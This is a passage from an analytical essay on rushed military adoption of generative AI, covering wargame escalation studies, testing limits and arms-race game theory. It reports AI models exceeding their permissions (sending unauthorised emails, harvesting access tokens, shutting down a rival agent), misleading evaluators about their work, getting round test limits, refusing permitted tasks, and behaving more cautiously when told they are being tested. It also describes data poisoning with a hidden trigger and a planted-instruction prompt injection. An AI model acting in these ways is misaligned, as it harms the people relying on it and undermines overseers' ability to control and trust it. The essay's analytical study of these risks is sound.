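| Coordinating targeting across Central Command | Weeks | Hours | Stanley |
| Preparing lists of proposed targets | Hours | Several minutes | Los Angeles Times |
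| A cyber task in an army division | 100 hours | 15 hours | MeriTalk |
| Incident reports for the football World Cup | 20 minutes | 90 seconds | MeriTalk |
| A submarine planning task | 160 hours | 10 minutes | The Decoder |

The first two claims come from the same testimony, and Stanley did not define where either task starts or ends. The army examples are more believable because they are modest and concern specific jobs. In the cyber case, the developers worked in a tent beside the soldiers who would use the tool. None of the six claims comes with a published measurement of whether the faster work was as good as the work it replaced.

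The submarine claim, that work went 960 times faster, is the most dramatic. It probably comes from the navy's December 2025 announcement of Ship OS, a shipbuilding programme that uses Palantir's software. In it, the navy reported the same saving for schedule planning at the submarine builder General Dynamics Electric Boat. If that is the source, the task is scheduling shipyard work, not planning patrols. A saving that large is plausible when people have been collecting data from separate systems by hand. It would help the navy in a war only if the shipyard used the better schedules to deliver submarines sooner.

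## What goes wrong when generative AI is deployed too early?

A generative AI system is deployed too early if it enters operational use before testing has shown that it is reliable enough for its task. A model that gets one answer in fifty wrong may be good enough for drafting memos but far too unreliable for listing targets.

### How errors reach the battlefield

A language model generates text that is likely given its training data and prompt, whether or not the text is true. It can place an enemy brigade in the wrong town as fluently as in the right one. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) points out that models also leave things out and cannot detect when important context is missing. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the reader has no claim to check.

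Such errors spread through ordinary staff work. One analyst pastes a model's summary into a briefing, another enters the claim in a database, and a planner later relies on the database without knowing that a model wrote the entry. The false intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship spread far enough that American forces started moving. AI agents add to the problem because each step builds on the last. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it has an 82 percent chance of completing ten steps without an error and a 55 percent chance of completing thirty.

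Models also perform worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call this "brittleness" and warn that even a change people would consider irrelevant can cause it. A targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Testing can hide the problem or make it worse. If a developer trains a model on landscapes from all over the world, but tests it only in Europe and keeps adjusting it until it does well there, the adjustments can make it worse in the tropics. A major war would also be unfamiliar to a language model, which has few good records of such wars to learn from.

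An enemy can also cause errors deliberately, for example by poisoning the training data. It plants material where a developer will collect it, so that the model misbehaves only when it meets a particular trigger, such as the name of a unit. Testers will miss this behaviour unless they happen to use the trigger, and Anthropic expects such hidden behaviour to be "especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

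Planting instructions is easier, because the enemy needs no access to the training data. A model receives its user's request and the documents it is reading as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for part of the request. An enemy could leave a file for American intelligence to find, containing an instruction for any AI system to omit a certain airfield from its summary. A chatbot that followed the instruction would write a misleading summary, but an agent could do more damage because it can send messages or change files. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model*, an analysis from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, warns that the Pentagon's drive to share data widely also gives intruders more to attack.

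The last safeguard is usually a person, who may trust the machine too much or have too little time to check it. If 20 people on 12-hour shifts checked 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's attention. Checking also achieves little if reviewers rely on the same faulty record as the software, as they did before the Minab strike.

Operators can make mistakes even when a system works correctly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) links the mistake to poor preparation for such conditions. She argues that fielding AI quickly leaves less time for training, so operators rehearse fewer of the situations they may face.

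Kreps proposes common rules for acting on AI output. Forces could act immediately on high-confidence identifications, but would need human review for medium-confidence ones and more intelligence for low-confidence ones. This could work for image recognition if testers had checked that the software's confidence scores matched its real accuracy. It suits language models less well, because they can give wrong answers with high confidence.

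### What "imperfect alignment" looks like

Hegseth's memorandum accepts "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, and AI companies' own reports show what that can look like. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had, in rare cases, sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. In internal trials, the model had also aggressively collected authentication tokens, which give access to accounts and services. NDTV reports that Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the model's drive to finish its task by any means, thought better prompts could correct it, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

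By August the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that, in tests designed to provoke it, the newer Mythos 5 model misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get round the limits of the test environment. When several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, the model shut down a competitor. It also resisted some permitted tasks because it judged them harmful.

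In a military, even mundane faults like these could be serious. A supply agent that reports an unfinished job as complete could leave a unit without fuel. An agent that collects access keys it does not need gives an intruder more to steal, and one that refuses a lawful task may do so when it is most needed.

Some problems have occurred outside tests. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, including one about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later retreated from that statement. The distinction would matter to a military trying to fix the fault, but much less to a neutral country whose network an American agent had just attacked.

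Alignment tests can stop a release. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, a month before its planned launch. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so caution does not seem to have delayed the company for long.

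Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. But METR based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

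Neither case shows that a military model has deceived its users or would turn against them. GPT-6.1 was never released to the public, and METR was judging the risk of catastrophe, not whether a model summarises intelligence correctly. The shelving is somewhat reassuring because OpenAI's tests caught the problem, but it also shows that a military cannot assume a newer model will behave better. METR's reasoning is more troubling for Hegseth's policy, because the Pentagon wants every new release within 30 days. If the risk is low mainly because today's models are not capable enough to do great harm, each more capable release weakens that reassurance.

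### How models behave in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) studied what language models do when they play national leaders in a crisis, using a design that others have since adapted. Eight agents, all using the same language model, each ran an invented country for 14 turns. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. They tested five models, with ten simulations for each of three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack.

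All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the 14 turns. GPT-3.5 escalated the most of the four ordinary commercial models, with its average escalation score in the neutral scenario rising from 10.15 to 26.02. Scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, in ways the researchers could not predict. In the neutral scenario, about 0.2 percent of the actions that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 took were nuclear, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, used nuclear weapons in about 7 percent of its actions.

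Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and its models are long obsolete, but newer models have not removed the concern. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The simulation randomly replaced some choices with more aggressive ones to represent accidents.

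Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Full nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. The models never made any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under time pressure. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of its games against those models. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The result still matters because military staffs usually work under deadlines.

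*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, found less nuclear use but considerable inconsistency. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. Benjamin Jensen also co-wrote the 2025 article that expected an overwhelming first-mover advantage, and four of his co-authors on the benchmark work at Scale AI, so the team has no obvious motive to make military AI look dangerous. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

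The researchers asked each crisis question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see the disagreement. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. The difference may partly reflect the countries' actual nuclear policies.

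Other experiments have tested whether models follow the law of war, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' design to an air conflict among six countries. The agents could choose from 30 actions, including strikes on five kinds of civilian target, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each of three models played 30 simulations. Gemini 2.5 struck at least one civilian target in 16.7 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7 percent.

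These figures are alarming partly because each simulation gave the models so many chances to act. Six agents taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns could take up to 252 actions, and Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes, or about one for every 70 possible actions. But the models' strikes also became deadlier as the conflict went on. Drinkall estimated from past attacks on similar targets that the average strike on a civilian or dual-use target would have killed 16.5 civilians in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones.

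### What better prompts can achieve

Elbaum and Panter think that users can control much of this behaviour without technical training. They reran the neutral scenario from the 2024 study with Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training, and tried several changes. One lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. The others added fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

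| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Request to balance objectives against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Request to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The request to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, which had averaged 0.08 per country in each simulation, or about six across all ten simulations. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since it still escalated somewhat after every change. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model that always advised restraint would score well but could be a poor adviser to a country under attack.

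Their finding that a few words can matter does hold for newer models. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. When he added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, their average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 on a 100-point scale, and it fell for all 20 models.

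A commander could use such a sentence to encourage restraint. But the experiment also shows that a model can look much safer when the prompt indicates that it is being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 26.8 to almost zero with the longer prompt, so an evaluator who used only that prompt would have learned very little about how the model behaved with the shorter one.

The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence and for 8 with it. With the sentence, civilian deaths came first for the other 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) found in an earlier experiment that GPT-4o mini gave civilian deaths less weight than any other cost. In the 2026 experiment, civilian deaths ranked second overall even without the added sentence. Newer models may therefore give them more weight,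 though the two experiments used different scenarios.

Prompts can also make a model more aggressive. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often. Frightened staff might write similar prompts in a real crisis.

### Do simulations predict behaviour in use?

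GPT-5.2 took part in both of the 2026 nuclear experiments, so their results can be roughly compared. In the multiple-choice test, it chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2 percent chance on each turn would give a 28 percent chance of at least one nuclear use per game. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games. Payne gave it an opponent, a history of broken promises and a contest to win, and these seem to have mattered a great deal. Neither figure therefore predicts what the model would do in a real headquarters.

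Military use differs from both experiments. Staff officers mostly ask a model to summarise reports or draft options, often in a system with its own instructions and documents, and people make the decisions. Jensen and colleagues call their multiple-choice format "not an approximation of use", and Drinkall does not claim to predict how model versions adapted for military use would behave.

The experiments also had no human players for comparison. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious. But few studies have put people and models through the same exercise, according to *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which compares six models with people in four exercises designed for training.

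The instability is more likely to carry over to real use than any particular rate of escalation. If a model's advice changes with a deadline, the name of a country or chance, it will probably change in a headquarters too, where all of these vary. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so a lower setting would reduce the randomness, but it would not remove the effect of wording. A staff can partly protect itself by asking important questions several times and in different ways.

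The military could also collect better evidence than any outside researcher. Kreps wants every AI-assisted recommendation to be logged with the time, model version and supporting evidence. With these records, testers could check whether the models that escalated in simulations also gave more aggressive advice to real staffs.

### Can testing fit into 30 days?

The V-22 Osprey shows what can happen when a programme cuts tests to meet a schedule. The aircraft takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. If it descends too fast while moving forward slowly, a rotor can sink into its own disturbed air and lose lift, a hazard called vortex ring state. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre cites a government audit which found that the programme planned 103 tests of this hazard but carried out only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000, vortex ring state caused a crash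 that killed 19 service members. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had been "more important than making sure we'd done all the testing we could".

Nobody can know whether the other 70 tests would have prevented the crash. Scharre argues that the Pentagon never decided the aircraft was worth the deaths, because it did not know how large the risk was. Skipping tests leaves decision-makers unaware of how much risk they are taking. A slow bureaucracy does not guarantee early testing. The F-35 took 25 years from first concept to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

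Hegseth's 30-day deadline creates similar pressure with every new model. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, his strategy applies a "wartime approach" to obstacles in testing, certification and security approval. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. The think tank broadly supports the strategy because it sees slow adoption as the Pentagon's traditional weakness. But it wants the board to pair each waiver with continuous evaluation and an audit trail, so that skipped checks do not accumulate and cause a programme to fail when the military needs it. It also warns that the deadline could make the Pentagon more dependent on a few suppliers whose models keep changing.

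Whether 30 days is enough for testing depends on how rare failures have to be. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If an expert takes 20 minutes to check each answer, this requires 1,000 hours, so six people could test one model for one use within the deadline. Testing it for 50 uses would take 300 people, and they would have to start again with the next model. If the acceptable failure rate were one in 100,000, testing the model for a single use would take about 600 people.

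These figures assume that software cannot do the checking. Software can check some work, such as dates extracted from a document, but judging a campaign plan still takes an expert. The developer will also have tested the model before release, but mostly for civilian uses.

Testers cannot save time by assuming that a new model will behave much like the last one. In the neutral scenario from 2024, GPT-4's average escalation score was less than half that of GPT-3.5, its predecessor from the same company. Jensen and colleagues found significant differences between 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models in their crisis scenarios. This matters to a command that has to change suppliers, as Central Command does. The new model might be better, but officers who had learned when to distrust the old one would have to learn again.

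### When is early use worth the risk?

People can also die while the military waits for more tests. Suppose that a tool for spotting incoming drones would save two soldiers a month, and that six more months of testing would remove a fault that might kill 50. Twelve soldiers whom the tool would have saved would die during the delay. If the fault had a one-in-ten chance of killing 50, the tests would save five lives on average, so the military should deploy the tool now. If the chance were one in two, the tests would save 25 on average, so it should wait. As with the V-22, nobody knows the chance without doing some of the tests.

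Some faults appear only in use, because testers cannot anticipate everything that soldiers and enemies will do. Kreps gives the example of Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors. Its developers updated it within days while units were using it in combat. Withholding official tools is also risky, because troops may find their own. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated operations on Telegram until the government banned the app from official devices in September 2024, fearing that Russia could use it to track movements or direct missiles.

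Militaries can find many of these faults without acting on the model's advice. A headquarters could run a new model alongside its staff for a few weeks, keep the output away from commanders, and compare it with the staff's own work. This would take some staff time but endanger nobody. The trial would not show how officers behave once they trust the model, so the military would still need exercises in which the model sometimes gives bad advice.

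Early use is cheapest where someone will notice a mistake quickly and can undo it.

| Task | Possible error | Who would notice? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a memo | Wrong detail | The writer, probably at once | Yes |
| Answering a maintenance question | Wrong part or procedure | A mechanic or inspector | Usually, if they notice before the aircraft flies |
| Summarising intelligence | Invented or missing report | Possibly nobody | Only until someone acts on it |
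| Running an agent on a military network | Deleted files or leaked access keys | Administrators, perhaps weeks later | Files yes, stolen secrets no |
| Proposing targets | A school on the target list | Nobody, if reviewers use the same data | Not after the strike |
| Advising in a nuclear crisis | Misreading the enemy's intentions | Perhaps the enemy first | Possibly not |

Most of the known work on GenAI.mil belongs near the top of the table, where a 30-day deadline does little harm. Most of Maven's work belongs further down. Work can also move down the table without anyone deciding that it should, for example when a planner uses a routine intelligence summary to choose a target.

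Early use also becomes harder to reverse as an organisation adapts to it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends tracking how long it takes to return to an earlier version of the software, but this measures only part of the problem. The army's Maven exercises suggest how far a military could cut its targeting staff. If it made those cuts permanent, it would need years to rebuild a staff that could work without a model, even though it could restore last month's model in an afternoon.

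## When does rivalry make both sides accept more risk?

A military can skip tests without pressure from a rival, as the V-22 programme did to meet a funding deadline. Having a rival adds another reason, because the rival may get ahead during the months spent on testing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this pressure leaves both sides worse off.

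### A game of testing and rushing

Suppose two states each have a new generative AI system and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to test it fully or rush it into service. Using invented payoffs, each state gets 3 if both test. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both rush, each gets 2, because both have unreliable systems and neither has a lead.

If its rival tests, a state gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If its rival rushes, the state gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. Rushing is better either way, so both states rush and get 2, although both would have got 3 by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to test doesn't solve it, because a state that believed its rival's promise would still do better by rushing.

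The tester's payoff of 1 assumes that it falls badly behind. A close follower recovers most of that loss by waiting a few months and adopting what works. If that raises its payoff to 2.5, testing becomes the better reply to a rusher, because rushing too would yield only 2. Rushing is still the better reply to a tester, so the stable outcome is that one state leads and the other follows.

Each state would rather lead, though, and nothing in the game determines which one will. If they cannot settle this, there is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each rushes with probability 2/3 and neither can gain by changing its odds. Rushing then yields 4 a third of the time and 2 the rest, for an average of 2.67, the same as testing. Both states rush 44 percent of the time, and both test only 11 percent of the time. Close following therefore eases the pressure to rush but does not remove it. Even if following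 had no disadvantage and the tester always got 3, each state would rush half the time in the hope of getting 4.

Accidents can remove the pressure to rush. If they lower every rusher's payoff by 1.2, a lone rusher gets 2.8, less than the 3 it would get by testing. When both rush, each gets 0.8, less than a tester would get against a rusher even if that payoff stayed at 1. Testing is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

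| Version | Both test | One rushes | Both rush | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester falls far behind | 3 each | Rusher 4, tester 1 | 2 each | Both rush |
| Tester follows closely | 3 each | Rusher 4, tester 2.5 | 2 each | One leads, one follows |
| Tester follows closely, accidents cost rushers 1.2 | 3 each | Rusher 2.8, tester 2.5 | 0.8 each | Both test |

States act on the loss they expect from accidents, and their estimate may be wrong. If the real loss is 1.2 but both governments believe it is 0.5, then in the first version they will rush and get 0.8 each instead of 3. Skipping tests also keeps them from discovering the mistake.

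*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a similar game in which two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of moving first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks look larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also found that risks that accumulate and threaten everyone could create conditions for cooperation.

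### Racing to the precipice

In these games a state either tests or rushes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI and each chooses how careful to be. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and the team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

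The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its safety level alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With n teams, each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The expected cost is ε/n, the added chance of disaster multiplied by the chance that this team is the one that wins. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain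 equals the cost, which happens at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. More enmity between teams also makes the race more dangerous, because losing is worse for each of them. A high μ makes the race safer because capability then matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

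The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set at 1.5. At this value, the largest possible lead in capability between teams is 1.5 times the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 75% | 33% |
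| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% |

Information about capabilities raises the danger because teams can see when cutting corners would help them. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. When all capabilities are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. If it were any more careful, the second team could gain by taking more risk to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

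At lower enmity, however, public information can be safer than private information, as the last column shows. More teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and they are less likely to win against many others. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

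### When does it help to know where a rival stands?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use a model in which a higher score improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The size of the improvement depends on what they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and an 88 percent chance when it is 10.

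More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is then more likely to decide who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. States that can see each other's capabilities compete less if those capabilities are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they are close. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness reaches about 6. Above that, the danger from close races outweighs the benefit of reduced competition, and private information is safer. A race is always at least as safe when states know nobody's capability, not even their own, as when each knows only its own.

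This result changes the advice that follows from the earlier model. Early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, governments can reduce risk by disclosing what they have. Near the end of a close race, disclosure may increase it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. Physicists published major results on nuclear fission while a bomb seemed remote, then began to conceal them once it seemed achievable.

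Their model also covers races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. This makes both states less careful, because each benefits less from its own caution. The addition is useful for military AI because neither the United States nor China will stop deploying systems just because the other was first.

### Why military adoption is a different kind of race

In both models, states compete for one prize, and the race ends when one of them wins it. But a military adopts generative AI through hundreds of separate uses over many years. If a rival fields a better planning tool first, the state is at a disadvantage in planning until its next update.

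Enmity in these models measures how much worse it is to lose than to win, so it can be low even between bitter rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect little corner-cutting on a next-generation fighter jet or tank. Following closely further reduces the harm from losing. In the earlier model, with two teams and public information, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.2 lowers the chance of disaster from 52 to 13 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy technologies before learning how to limit their risks. It similarly finds that a laggard facing only a moderate adversary does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

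The models also assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. But a faulty supply agent mainly harms the military that uses it, while a faulty targeting system mainly harms people near the target. A military has a stronger reason to test a system if it would suffer from the failures itself, as in the third version of the opening game. That reason is weaker when the victims would be foreign civilians, unless the government cares about them or expects to be held responsible.

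Finally, safety is included in these models only as something that slows a competitor down. But military testing often improves performance, and a system that fails in combat gives no advantage. A commander under attack may still want an untested tool, but in much military work safety and speed conflict less than the models imply. The models fit best where one success could be hard to reverse, as in a cyberattack that leaves hidden access to a rival's networks.

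### Cutting tests and cutting time

Competition can be harmful even without a decisive prize. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre describes a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries shorten testing to field AI before their competitors. Commanders have good reason to resist this because they want equipment they can trust. But armed forces are used to accidents. From 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, and accidents of all kinds caused nearly 32 percent of deaths in the force. A military that regards such losses as part of its work may accept a few more if it thinks a rival is about to overtake it.

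There is little direct evidence that foreign rivalry causes militaries to skip tests. Scharre suggests that commercial competition may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots, but his best-documented military case, the V-22, involved a budget deadline. Hegseth's 2026 memorandum, which accepts imperfect alignment for speed, is closer to what Scharre feared. It shows how a government justifies taking more risk, but not how much testing the Pentagon would have done without competition from China.

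Scharre also worries about the contest in speed that Robert Work described, in which each side automates more decisions to keep up with the other. Neither gains a lasting lead, and both end up with less control. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions a battlefield "singularity", and American writers have called a similar idea "hyperwar".

Suppose it takes 30 minutes to gather a country's leaders and brief them on a clash at sea. If each side needs ten minutes to respond to the other's last move, three more moves happen before the leaders can decide anything. If each side needs only one minute, thirty more moves happen, and leaders who may want to end the fighting have been briefed on a situation that no longer exists.

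Financial markets have already had a contest like this. Trading firms use software that buys and sells within milliseconds, which has contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices move violently before people can react. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading for a set time when prices move too fast. Scharre points out that a regulator can impose such a halt on every trader, while no authority can impose one on rival states, which would have to agree on it themselves. States would also need the halt more than traders do, because a missile strike can't be undone, whereas traders can correct prices the next day.

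The comparison fits automated weapons and cyber operations better than a language model drafting a plan. Ships and aircraft still take hours or days to move, which leaves time to check the draft. But generative AI can reduce human control over decisions even if nobody orders it. At the 5,000 targets a day that Maven has reportedly reached, 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts would have less than three minutes for each target, so a human could approve every strike and still have little chance of catching a mistake.

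### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also the reasons to avoid it. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, and it is the prize for which the case for racing seems strongest. The race assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

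If both are true, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could escape this danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely given the size of the data centres and the power they need. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side had time for safety.

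A successful project would bring further dangers. An AI that can defeat the armed forces of great powers can also defeat those of the country that built it, so losing control of it would be catastrophic. A decisive lead probably requires the AI's abilities to improve faster than rivals can copy them, which leaves less time to work out how to control it. Even if the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country's courts, legislature and army.

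Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same.

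*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that competition drives safety to the minimum. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By this measure, any state that slows down for safety loses security, so both states race. But the measure leaves out harm from accidents, so the conclusion follows largely from the choice of measure.

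The main dispute is therefore over how bad an accident has to be to turn the race into a trust dilemma. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the chance has to be 50 percent.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add the size of the winner's advantage. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

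| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of winning | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

If the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, it may pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

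These results suggest that Katzke and Futerman go too far in saying that any non-negligible danger would make both powers prefer restraint. In one of their own examples, the United States would choose to race if it saw a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China would build one if the United States did not.

The trap mostly doesn't apply to ordinary military systems. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that gradual improvements spread to other states and give nobody a decisive advantage. American staffs' ability to write plans in six hours is unlikely to lead China to bomb American data centres. Iran did attack commercial data centres in the Gulf, but it was already at war.

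Their method does apply here, since advocates of racing must still accept everything that their assumptions imply. If Jensen and colleagues are right that the first mover in agentic warfare gains a decisive advantage, China has strong reasons to sabotage the American effort or rush its own, and a plan for moving first should account for that reaction. If the advantage is smaller, the United States has time for a few more months of testing.

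### Misjudging a rival

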